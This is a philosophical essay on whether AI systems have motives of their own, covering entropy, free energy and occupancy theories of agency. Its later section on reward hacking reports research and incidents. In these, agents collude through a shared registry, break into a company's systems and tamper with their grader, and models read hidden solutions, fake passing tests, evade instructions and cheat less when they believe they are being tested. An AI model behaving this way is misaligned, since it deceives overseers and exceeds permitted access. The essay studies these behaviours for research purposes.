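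Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-production, as researchers have done with cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules) and with programs that rewrite their own rules. But Jaeger denies that such a program would be alive, because an organism has no separate layer of software. DNA specifies the sequence of a protein, but the protein folds into a working shape only in the right physical surroundings, and the cell needs folded proteins to read its DNA. Jaeger and Kiefer both rely on the separation of software from hardware in computers, but only Kiefer appeals to noise.

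Jaeger also argues that algorithms are confined to a "small world" of well-defined problems and are therefore extremely unlikely to achieve true general intelligence. This part of the argument now looks weaker than the rest. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that AI has no goals of its own, but credits language models with remarkable intelligence and argues that they absorb a sense of what is relevant from human writing. Evidence about whether AI has its own motives does not settle how capable it is, or vice versa.

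### Needs without metabolism

If goals come from metabolism, building an agent with its own goals means building something that metabolises. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, look for an easier way. They set two requirements for an agent to be the source of its own needs and values. *Autonomy* means that the agent consists of processes that keep one another going and are precarious, meaning that they would break down without one another. *Adaptivity* means that the agent notices when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and changes course.

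Habits can meet the first requirement without metabolism. Each cigarette a smoker lights helps sustain the habit that leads to the next one, and the habit may die out if the smoker stops. The habit can persist even though it harms the smoker's body. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that a robot with self-sustaining habits could judge situations as good or bad by whether they let those habits continue. This also accounts for people wanting many things that do nothing to keep them alive, which is hard to explain by survival alone.

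Kiverstein and colleagues defend the free energy principle as a tool for modelling such agents, although they accept that it also fits pendulums. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam can start to swing in step, and a scientist may describe each as inferring the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, the system chooses among actions by comparing the free energy it expects from each. Their example is a simulated bacterium that could run forwards or tumble into a new direction. It tumbled while it was still learning from tumbling, and ran when it expected to find more food.

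They credit this simulated bacterium with adaptivity, because it used changes in its free energy as feedback on how well it was doing, but they do not claim that it had biological autonomy. On Kiefer's view it could not be motivated, since it existed only in a program. The example shows that regulation of this kind does not need noisy hardware, but it is weak evidence that the bacterium had needs. Its makers gave it its preference for food, and nothing in it would have decayed without it.

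Critics also doubt that the free energy principle can describe an agent whose way of life changes. As Kiverstein and colleagues report, Di Paolo and others object that it describes systems that return to a steady state and keep no trace of their past, whereas organisms go through irreversible changes such as metamorphosis. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system can keep moving between temporary patterns without settling into any of them, but acknowledge that nobody has yet built the models that would show this.

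### Drives that evolved

Heylighen combines self-production with natural selection. An external force, such as a chemical potential or the sun's energy, drives a flame or a hurricane. In organisms, evolution has turned that force into an internal drive to survive, grow and reproduce. Evolution has also given them what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill them. For example, an animal spits out a berry because it tastes bitter, before any poison can harm it.

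Kiefer thus describes the flame as driving itself, while Heylighen describes it as driven by its surroundings. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the flame's heat keeps the burning going while the fuel provides the energy. Whether the drive comes "from within" depends on whether the fuel counts as part of the flame. Similarly, whether a squirrel's hunger belonged to the squirrel or to its environment depended on where the boundary between them was drawn.

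Heylighen observes that a data centre needs electricity and cooling, but this flow of energy plays no role in the AI's decisions. If the power failed, the program would stop without trying to restore it. On this view, a language model has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". The contrast cannot rest only on where the values came from, because no animal chose to dislike bitter tastes, and people acquire many of their values from their parents and still hold them as their own. Heylighen's case depends on the further claim that biological values regulate a body that can fail.

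In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) defines biological agency as the ability to capture energy, maintain oneself and reproduce, and warns that machines might acquire it long before they become superintelligent. Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and energy audits to detect any that had begun to do so. If a solar-powered robot controlled by ordinary digital chips sought out light, repaired itself and built copies of itself, it would be a biological agent by Hossaini's definition but would have no motives by Kiefer's.

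### The functionalist reply

Functionalists would object to any account that ties motives to a particular kind of hardware. They hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its role, which consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other mental states. If a household robot has an internal state that persists when it finds the fridge empty and then sends it to the shop, a functionalist will say that the robot wants to get milk, whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

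Kiefer's own definition of desire is partly functional, since it identifies desires by their role in generating action from within. A functionalist can accept that definition and argue that the robot satisfies it, because the robot's state starts the trip to the shop without a further command from outside.

Kiefer answers that many materials can hold the same knowledge, but life consists in spontaneous activity, and a program does not have such activity just because it represents it. Kiefer also uses the proposed identity of the two free energies to argue against functionalism. If the physical entropy of a brain fixes how uncertain its beliefs are, a system with different physics would not have exactly the same beliefs, even if it processed information in the same way.

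The point about beliefs shows at most that a digital system's beliefs would differ in their fine detail, not that the system lacks desires. The point about life is stronger, because a simulation often lacks the properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated fire, for example, does not heat the room. But a simulated pocket calculator does add, and the robot does bring home the milk. Kiefer needs a reason to think that wanting is more like burning than like adding, and the broad definition of life presupposes this without showing it.

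Suppose two robots run the same program and sometimes choose at random. One takes its random numbers from electrical noise and the other from a recording of that noise, so they behave identically. Kiefer regards hardware noise as only a first step, because variability in organisms runs through the whole system. If the noise affected every part of the first robot, and the recording reproduced all of it in the second, Kiefer would have to say that the first may have motives and the second has none.

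That position is consistent, but it weakens Kiefer's practical reason for caring about depth, which was that people will make wrong predictions about systems that only seem to have motives. Here the same predictions succeed for both robots. Kiefer could reply that no digital system could match an organism so closely, but the argument would then rest on an empirical claim about what digital systems can do rather than on what a motive is.

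### Which premises carry the weight

The premises about knowledge and constraints do little to separate organisms from machines. A running computer has both constraints and a flow of energy, and an animal without energy also stops acting. Kiefer's description of digital hardware is broadly correct, but organisms suppress noise too. Cells correct errors when they copy their DNA, and an organism whose genes changed with every fluctuation would soon die. Kiefer grants that the genetic code constrains living things, but considers it a very incomplete explanation of motivation, especially in large and complex animals.

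Much more depends on the premise that small-scale variability drives what the whole organism does. Kiefer offers three main examples. When simple agents synchronise their decisions, those decisions can affect the behaviour of a larger agent they make up. Groups of developing embryos withstand disruption better than single embryos. A collection of active inference agents can behave like a spin glass, a physical system of many interacting magnets. These examples show that activity at one scale can shape activity at another, but not that random physical fluctuations are the cause. Researchers can also run models of interacting agents on the same computers that are supposed to lack this kind of organisation.

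Better evidence that noise affects behaviour would still not show that noise gives rise to motives. Suppose that a fluctuation in a woman's brain tips her choice between tea and water. The fluctuation explains why she chose tea, but her thirst explains why she wanted a drink. On Kiefer's own account, a specific value of this kind is a constraint. It is also unclear why a random fluctuation should be more her own than a taste for tea that she learned from her parents.

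Closure of constraints gives a better explanation, which is that the thirst is hers because it belongs to a body that will fall apart unless she drinks. This explanation does not require noise to drive her actions, and it does not obviously exclude digital machines. If a digital computer controlled a body that had to keep rebuilding itself, including the computer's own chips, the whole system would seem to pass Nave's test for having its own existence as a goal. Anyone who wanted to exclude it would have to add Jaeger's condition that software and hardware must be inseparable, or Kiefer's that physical variability must drive the system's decisions. They would then have to explain why a system that can lose everything by failing to act still has no motive to act.

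## Does entropy alone produce purposeful behaviour?

An occupancy agent that is low on energy heads straight for food, as if it wanted to eat. The same agent would wander aimlessly if it could neither die nor run out of energy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that in open space, with little to restrict movement, the best way to occupy future paths is a random walk, where the agent picks every available action equally often. They consider energy stores and absorbing states, such as death, critical for interesting behaviour. The agent's apparent purpose therefore depends heavily on how the model treats death.

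### Would an entropy seeker avoid death?

Death has zero value in the simulations because a dead agent has no choices left. Kiefer objects that this is plausible only in a toy model. When a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down and the entropy of the whole system rises. An agent that seeks only entropy should therefore be drawn to death, unless it already distinguishes itself from the world.

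Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 must choose between two doors. One leads to a room where it will always have four actions with predictable results. The other leads to death, but this time the remains don't lie still. At every step they drift at random to one of 100 equally likely successor states. The drifting adds nothing to the entropy of the agent's actions, because nobody chooses it, but it adds ln 100, or 4.61 nats, to the entropy of outcomes at each step. If the theory's two weights, α for actions and β for outcomes, are both 1, then

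V(room) = ln 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 13.9

V(death) = ln 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 46.1

The agent chooses death by about 3.8 trillion to 1. Foresight makes matters worse, since with a discount factor of 0.99 the odds rise to about 10¹³⁸ to 1. The result depends on β:

| Weight β on unpredictable outcomes | Value of death (nats) | Value of the room (nats) | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 13.9 | 262,144 to 1 for the room |
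| 0.1 | 4.6 | 13.9 | about 4,200 to 1 for the room |
| 0.3 | 13.8 | 13.9 | about even |
| 1 | 46.1 | 13.9 | about 3.8 trillion to 1 for death |

The example assumes that outcomes are random only after death. Living bodies are full of random motion too, and if each action in the room led to one of more than 25 equally likely outcomes, the agent would choose the room even with β at 1. Kiefer's conclusion therefore holds only if an animal's remains are less predictable at each step than the living animal and its surroundings.

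It also requires the unpredictability to continue. The occupancy objective counts the new uncertainty that arises at each step, not how disordered a state is. Suppose death scattered the agent's remains to one of 100 places, where they stayed still. The agent would gain 4.6 nats once from dying and nothing afterwards, so it would choose the room by about 2,600 to 1. The molecules of a decomposed body keep moving, but that motion counts only if the model includes them.

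### What the reply concedes

The best reply for the occupancy view is to set β to zero, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did by default, so that only the agent's own choices count. Death then has no value, however much the molecules move, because a dead agent makes no choices. This also seems closer to what people mean by keeping their options open, since scattering a person's molecules gives that person no new options.

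But if this reply is right, the motive is the entropy of *actions*, not entropy as such, and the theory must specify in advance which events are actions. Suppose a man's hands shake unpredictably. Under the theory, the tremor makes his life more valuable if each shake is an action, but not if the shakes are events that happen to him. In a simulation, the programmer settles such questions by writing a list of actions. The worked example supports Kiefer's conclusion that the agent's survival instinct comes partly from this division of the model into actions and states, and not simply from long-term entropy.

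Reward maximisers and occupancy agents both need a list of actions, which determines what they can do. For an occupancy agent, the list also determines what is worth doing.

Setting β to zero also eliminates some of the theory's results. In one simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, for example, an agent left a fence open almost all the time so that its pet could roam, but only when the agent gave weight to the entropy of outcomes (a positive β).

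In their more recent statement of the theory, Moreno-Bote and colleagues accept that a body imposes constraints and boundary conditions on the objective. Kiefer and the occupancy theorists both think constraints give the drive its direction, so their remaining dispute is narrow. Kiefer wants those constraints to include the boundary between agent and world, which the occupancy theorists take for granted.

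Kiefer also has to explain why living things avoid death if entropy drives them. The deep alignment paper describes an organism's characteristic states as a local minimum of free energy. Moving towards pain or death raises free energy, so the organism turns back, even though its eventual dissolution would serve the wider increase in entropy. Similarly, a ball in a hollow on a mountainside stays there even though the valley is lower.

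This explanation works for an agent that responds only to the local entropy gradient. An agent that could plan further ahead would have a reason to seek its own dissolution, because that would produce more entropy. Kiefer doubts that intelligent behaviour in general rests on an infinitely deep search through possible policies, which the occupancy principle appears to require. But people can foresee their own dissolution, and few count the extra entropy in its favour, so limited foresight does not seem to be what keeps them alive.

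### The first comparisons

Even if every theory needs constraints, they may still predict different behaviour under the same ones. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, tested all three principles in a grid world and on a cart with a pole, where the agents could observe everything. Empowerment agents favoured unstable balance points, such as the pole's upright position, from which small pushes lead to very different outcomes. They and the free energy (active inference) agents kept to a small set of states and actions, while the maximum occupancy agents kept exploring.

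*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared*, a poster on the work by Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz, reported that a tiny preference for a food source was enough to make the active inference agent's behaviour deterministic. In a later version of the grid experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an agent maximising its empowerment over five steps moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. They also proved that in a deterministic, fully observable world with an infinite, discounted time horizon, their active inference agent is equivalent to a reward maximiser that earns one point for every step it stays alive.

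Kiefer replied that these tests left out the situation active inference was designed for. When an agent can see everything, the ambiguity term in its expected free energy has no effect. Kiefer also wondered whether occupancy agents would do as well in less predictable worlds, where avoiding risk matters more.

### A world with uncertain food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made the comparison in September 2026, using their 5 × 5 grid with two food sources eight steps apart. The agent can check whether a source is full only by visiting it. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put, and spends one unit of energy. A full source restores 15 units, half the agent's maximum. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling.

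One step after leaving a full source, the agent can be 80% sure that the food is still there. After eight steps, the time it takes to cross the grid, it can be only 51% sure. A trip to the other corner therefore uses eight units of energy for a roughly even chance of finding food.

The occupancy agent used a β of zero. The active inference agent preferred all combinations of place and energy equally, except that it assigned a preference of one in a million to having no energy. Its inverse temperature, d, determined how consistently it chose the action with the lowest expected free energy. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead.

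The occupancy agent switched between exploring and seeking food at around 15 units of energy. The active inference agent also behaved more variably when it had plenty of energy, so this switch does not by itself favour the occupancy principle.

Raising d made the active inference agent survive longer but explore less. At d = 0.5 it lived for an average of 539 steps, and the entropy of its position was 2.7 nats, as if it had divided its time equally among 15 cells. At d = 10 it lived for 4,883 steps, but the entropy was 0.7 nats, equivalent to two cells. At this setting it spent 99.8% of its time on a single food source.

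At d = 0.8, the two agents lived for a similar time and chose their actions with similar variability, yet they used the grid differently:

| | Occupancy agent | Active inference agent (d = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips between food sources per thousand steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Share of time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Share of time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

No value of d gave the active inference agent as many trips or as wide a spread over the grid as the occupancy agent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent both explores and survives, while active inference trades one for the other. The results support this conclusion for agents with that lifespan. But active inference agents with d at or below 1 were the shortest-lived in the study, and more cautious ones lived much longer. As for Kiefer's question about unpredictable worlds, the occupancy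 agent coped, but an agent designed mainly to stay alive would do better to stay near the food.

The design of the grid also matters. Observations are clear only at the food sources, so every step away from them adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity for the active inference agent. This gives it reason to stay near food for information as well as energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that such an agent would explore more broadly in a world where many hidden things were uncertain. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but its five-step horizon was too short to take the other corner into account. A ten-step horizon would have required comparing about 9.8 million action sequences instead of 3,125.

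### The price of dying

The active inference agent did not avoid death automatically either. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to assign an expected free energy to being dead, and the agent's behaviour depended on the value they chose. When they set it to zero, all but the more deterministic agents came to rank being nearly dead above having a full store of energy, probably because ambiguity adds to expected free energy only while an agent is alive.

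A preference of one in a million for being dead implies a penalty of −ln(10⁻⁶), or 13.8 nats, for each step spent dead. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of such steps adds up to 100 times as much, so the death penalty consistent with that preference is about 1,382. With this penalty, the agents survived for longer, but they covered much less of the grid and hardly varied their behaviour when energy was low. For the main experiments, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose a penalty of 100, which let the agent both survive and explore. This choice helped the active inference agent in a comparison that gave credit for exploring.

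Kiefer contrasted active inference, in which the preferences encode a survival instinct, with the occupancy principle, which relies on a hidden survival instinct. The experiment makes this contrast seem less sharp, because whether either agent avoids death depends on its designer. An active inference agent does so if the designer penalises death heavily enough, and an occupancy agent does so if the designer gives it no actions to choose from once it is dead.

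In their discussion, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Kiefer's comparison and largely accept it. They agree that the pressure to stay alive is explicit in active inference, whereas in the occupancy principle it is implicit in the treatment of terminal states. This explains how their agent works but does not answer the objection that real death raises entropy. They set the value of a state without energy to zero, which follows from the theory when β is zero. With a positive β, this choice would need a separate justification, because the food sources would keep filling and emptying at random after the agent died.

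More simulations of this kind could not settle that objection, because the modeller decides what happens after death. Simulations can show that an objective and a set of constraints are enough to produce some behaviour. These ones refute the idea that a drive towards variety must make an agent aimless, but they do not show whether animals have such a drive.

### Moving around and finding out

An agent can visit many places and still learn little. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines exploration by the evidence an agent collects. One way of acting explores at least as well as another if someone could use its records to simulate, as closely as they liked, the records the other would have produced. The simulation method must work in every world the agent might be in. By this standard, a tourist who reads the bus timetable has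 explored the network better than one who rides the same bus all day, provided the timetable also describes that bus.

Viteri and colleagues built a five-state world in which only one opening action reveals a hidden fact about how the world works. They weighted action entropy and outcome entropy equally and considered policies that depend only on the current state. Every optimal occupancy agent takes the revealing action one time in three.

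Empowerment did worse in another of their examples. At the start, the agent must choose between finding out whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a display whose digits it controls. An agent that maximises its long-run average empowerment always chooses the display. By contrast, an agent that maximises the total information it gains about which world it is in never chooses a strictly worse way of exploring, as long as there are finitely many possible worlds and it initially gives each a nonzero probability.

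These worlds are artificial, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Neither seeking varied futures nor seeking control guarantees that an agent will learn what it could about its world. The trips between food sources are therefore limited evidence, because they show how widely an agent moves rather than how much it discovers.

### From small worlds to large models

The occupancy principle has worked in larger systems than grids, such as the simulated four-legged robot of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare an occupancy-seeking robot of this type with one rewarded for moving to the right. The first walks, jumps and turns, while the second ends up only running to the right. The comparison illustrates how a narrow reward can narrow behaviour, but it provides little evidence about richer rewards.

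They also suggest that the paths an agent seeks to occupy could include paths of neural activity, such as planning and thinking. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2024) took a small step in this direction in *Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*. They used an occupancy-seeking controller to drive a recurrent neural network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) with fixed weights. Two of its units controlled an agent's movement, and the agent came to occupy all the space available to it.

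Empowerment has also been tested on simulated robots, though in combination with reward. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya found that the combination improved early performance and gave competitive final results. This is evidence that empowerment can help an agent pursue a reward, but not that it could replace one.

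All these systems are far smaller than current language models. Developers use entropy terms when they train large models, but they combine them with a reward or a reference model. Whether any of the three objectives could produce useful behaviour on its own at that scale remains an open question.

Computing power may not be the main obstacle. A language model acts by choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose it has 100,000 tokens to choose from at every step and is trained only to maximise the entropy of its future choices. Its best policy would be to choose among them almost uniformly, which would produce gibberish with an entropy of about 11.5 nats per token. The model would also avoid the marker that ends a text, because ending the text would leave it with no further choices. To get meaningful text, developers would have to make nonsense end the text too, perhaps by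 stopping the model whenever a reader lost interest. The model might then write varied and readable prose, but the readability would come from the readers' interest, not from maximising entropy alone.

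## Does reward hacking show that an AI system lacks motives?

A language model rewarded for holding its readers' interest might learn to end every paragraph on a cliffhanger without writing anything worth reading. This would be reward hacking, and Kiefer argues that we should expect it from systems with no motives of their own. The more common explanation is that the designer specified the reward badly. The two explanations differ on what should make hacking more or less frequent, so evidence can help us choose between them.

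### What counts as hacking

Kiefer discusses a definition by Skalse and colleagues in which a system hacks its reward when it maximises a proxy for the designer's goal and the proxy diverges from that goal. For example, a cleaning robot that loses a point for every mess it sees can get a perfect score by never looking at messy rooms. Kiefer adds that a program may apply even a hard-coded reward in a way its designer did not intend.

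Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hacking in which an agent modifies itself. In wireheading, it changes its own sensors, as the robot would if it switched off its camera. In reward tampering, it changes the reward function, perhaps by rewriting the rule so that messes earn points. Kiefer imagines that a powerful language model might similarly seize resources to ensure it received only easily predictable text, or edit the memory that stores its score.

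### An agent with no reason to refrain

Kiefer thinks it is misleading to call reward hacking a perversion of the designer's wishes, since the system is only doing what its objective requires. Kiefer finds it unsettling that an agent pursuing only reward has "no possible grounds for diverging" from the hack. A gardener who could easily fool her employer might still water the plants because she likes them, but a pure reward maximiser has nothing that corresponds to liking plants. Kiefer therefore expects hacking to increase, other things being equal, as agents come to understand the world and themselves better.

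One remedy is a homeostatic objective, which requires the agent to keep certain quantities near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. A machine that has to keep 100 paperclips in a box has no reason to turn the planet into paperclips. It might also avoid its own destruction, because being destroyed would take it through states far from its targets. Spreading the objective over many small local calculations, instead of storing it as one number, might make tampering harder still. Kiefer accepts these advantages but thinks they don't solve the underlying problem, because a robot that has to keep its battery reading near 80% can still jam the gauge at 80%.

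For Kiefer, the underlying problem is that a simulated agent could never want to change what controls it, because any decision to do so would have to serve its current objective. Suppose the robot earns a point for each of ten clean rooms and could rewrite the rule to give itself 100 points for each dirty one. Under the current rule, cleaning is worth 10 points and rewriting is worth nothing, so it cleans. If it instead wants the largest possible number in its memory, it rewrites the rule. It has no reason in either case to become an agent that wants something else.

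Kiefer calls such a change "controller hacking" and thinks living things do it all the time. People change their habits and acquire new tastes. Organisms shift the levels at which they regulate their bodies and can lastingly weaken even innate fears. Through long practice, meditators change how they direct their attention. Kiefer claims that only entropy maximisation can explain this ability to move beyond built-in drives.

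The robot example weakens the claim that a pure reward maximiser must hack. Whether the robot tampers depends on whether it judges its plans by its current reward rule or by the reward it will later receive, and a programmer could build either version on the same chip. It is also odd to say that an agent lacks motives when its fault is pursuing one thing relentlessly. Kiefer can reply that the pursuit belongs to the program and not to an agent, but that reply relies on the separate argument that simulated agents have no endogenous motivation. Reward hacking would then illustrate that argument without adding evidence for it, unless a lack of motives predicts something that a badly chosen reward does not.

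### Hacking in trained language models

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated computing environment. The agents found a software registry that they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

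This fits Kiefer's picture of capable agents that pursue a score by any available means. But the investigators also found agents that refused, held back, or helped others without benefit to themselves. Agents with no possible reason to depart from their score should not have done these things. However, Brennan and colleagues caution that the observations do not establish how any of this behaviour arose.

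Controlled experiments allow firmer conclusions. A model that seeks a high score and one that seeks to do what its developers intend will act alike as long as the grader, which scores the outputs, rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

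The researchers tested copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier copy were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to hack its reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

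So more reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, as Kiefer would expect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites similar evidence from a different family of models, with exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. Yet the o3 result hardly looks like an absence of motive. The late copy's belief about what the grader wanted guided its actions, much as a belief about where to find milk guides a thirsty person. A functionalist would say that the copy wanted the grader's approval. Kiefer would deny this because of the hardware, and the experiment cannot settle the disagreement because both views predict the same broken promises.

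The expectation that hacking grows with sophistication has less support. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity puzzles and found no systematic relationship between how many a model could solve honestly and how often it tried to cheat. This result does not refute Kiefer's claim, which assumes that other things are equal, because the models differ in their training. But it suggests that training matters more than sophistication.

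### What makes models cheat less

If hacking comes from a badly specified task, clearer instructions should reduce it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this on 89 programming tasks. In each one they left a folder that contained the solution and the tests, and software recorded whether the agent opened them. They then varied what they told the agent. The table shows the share of runs in which it used the folder:

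| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

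For four of the five models, a vague warning cut cheating roughly in half, and precise instructions almost ended it. Some unwarned runs may not have been cheating in any ordinary sense. In one, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Other cases look more like evasion. When told not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts inside it, reasoning that the instruction prohibited only reading.

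Kouremetis and colleagues found a similar pattern. With no instruction about cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of the puzzles, mostly by searching the web for published solutions. An instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately lowered this to 18.6%, and a stricter one lowered it to 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2% to 8.7% and then to zero. The stricter instruction included a threat of automatic failure, so even an agent that cared only about its score had a reason to obey it. The milder one included no threat, so its effect is harder to explain that way. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under the stricter instruction, and some switched from searching the web to looking for answers in their own computing environment.

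Better rewards also help reduce reward hacking. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model to write stories and measured repeated phrases, a common sign that a model is exploiting flaws in how its output is judged. With a standard kind of reward, the repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58. With a redesigned reward, it fell to 7.52. But closing every loophole is difficult. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, asked to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks, found them in 409. Some tasks had several independent exploits, so fixing one left the others open.

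Monitoring can catch reward hacking that better rewards don't prevent, but current monitors are unreliable. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models had to find the cheating commands in records of 169 agent runs. A typical run contained hundreds of commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms.

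A flawed reward makes hacking possible but not inevitable, since developers can reduce hacking without changing the reward. In an experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model learned during training to define its own test function that always reported success, and it did this with an incorrect solution in 49.8% of its responses. When the researchers added a regularisation method called PPR to the training, the model hacked much less and kept its gains in accuracy, although the loophole remained.

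These results mostly favour the ordinary explanation, broadened to include how training shapes a model's habits. Kiefer's diagnosis applies equally to every model on digital hardware, so it cannot explain why their hacking rates differ so much. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the AI safety company Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

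Low rates of cheating may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which an added line told Anthropic's models that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This supports Kiefer's warning that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. But the warning applies whatever the hardware, and such inconsistency can result from a system's motives, as it does when an employee works hard only while the manager is watching.

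### Addiction and diet cola

Living things hack their rewards too. Kiefer treats dopamine as having evolved, roughly, to reinforce behaviour that helps an animal survive and flourish. People can trigger the reward without the benefit by taking drugs or by having electrodes stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, and this stimulation can also become addictive. If reward hacking showed that a system had no motives, it would seem to show that people with addictions have none either, yet they often want something desperately.

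Kiefer replies that such behaviour is pathological in humans, even if it is rational in the short term, whereas it would be normal for a pure reward maximiser. Kiefer claims only that entropic motivation usually prevents short-sighted hacking, so a few exceptions do not refute the claim.

But not all human reward hacking is pathological. People who drink diet cola get the taste of sugar without the energy that led humans to evolve a liking for it, and nobody considers this an illness. People also use contraception without any loss of motivation. We call addiction a disease because it destroys other things the person values, such as health, work and family. Those other values also give people reasons to resist it. A father may stop drinking for his daughter's sake, and his love for her is a specific attachment, or what Kiefer would call a constraint. An agent that cares about more than one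 thing can therefore have reasons not to hack its reward, and we can explain those reasons without appealing to entropy.

### Can a program change what controls it?

The argument from controller hacking is harder to test, because ordinary learning already changes how a program behaves. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. One version counts how often its environment rewards each choice and matches its own choices to those frequencies. Suppose people have rewarded it 90 times for following the rule and 10 times for completing the task, so it chooses the task 10% of the time. If it then moves to an environment that rewards only task completion, it will choose the task a third of the time after 35 rounds and half the time after 80. If it had started with twice as much experience in the same proportions, each change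 would have taken twice as many rounds.

Kiefer accepts that programs adjust themselves in this way, but points out that the rule for making adjustments stays fixed. Every simulated agent has a base level of code that it cannot rationally change from inside the simulation, whereas Kiefer thinks that no level of control in a living thing is unchangeable in principle. That contrast depends on how far down one looks. A woman who takes up meditation may change her habits, her goals and even the connections in her brain, but she cannot change the physical laws that govern her neurons. Kiefer needs a reason to count a program's base code as a limit on its motives but not the laws of physics as a limit on hers.

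The woman presumably also began to meditate because of something she already wanted, such as feeling calmer. Kiefer raises this objection and grants that one can always describe the pursuit of a specific goal as satisfying a preference. Kiefer answers that free energy includes an entropy term as well as a preference term, so there must be more to motivation than preferences. But a simulated active inference agent's free energy has the same two terms. To say that only the woman can go beyond her preferences, Kiefer again has to rely on the claim that entropy moves her physically.

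### Entropy seekers and noise

If seeking entropy protects an agent from the traps of seeking reward, it should not create similar traps. Kiefer thinks that entropy maximisation is the basis of curiosity, but Viteri and colleagues show that an agent that pursues entropy can become absorbed in noise, like a viewer who watches television static because it never repeats.

In the alarm environment, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or keep the display. The display shows digits that the agent controls and a colour that changes at random. Whichever option the agent chooses, it will notice if the alarm rings.

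Suppose an agent's reward is its surprise at each observation, which on average equals the entropy of its forecast. The first observation earns it 2 bits whether or not it keeps the display. After that, each random colour earns 1 bit, while a blank display earns nothing. The first check of the alarm also earns more for an agent that kept the display, on average 0.81 bits instead of 0.5, because that agent has learned less. So the agent always keeps the display, however much it values future reward. Waiting does not make up for the missed answer, since an alarm that has been silent for a year may still ring tomorrow. In the worst case, someone who had only the agent's records could do no better than guess whether the alarm would ever ring.

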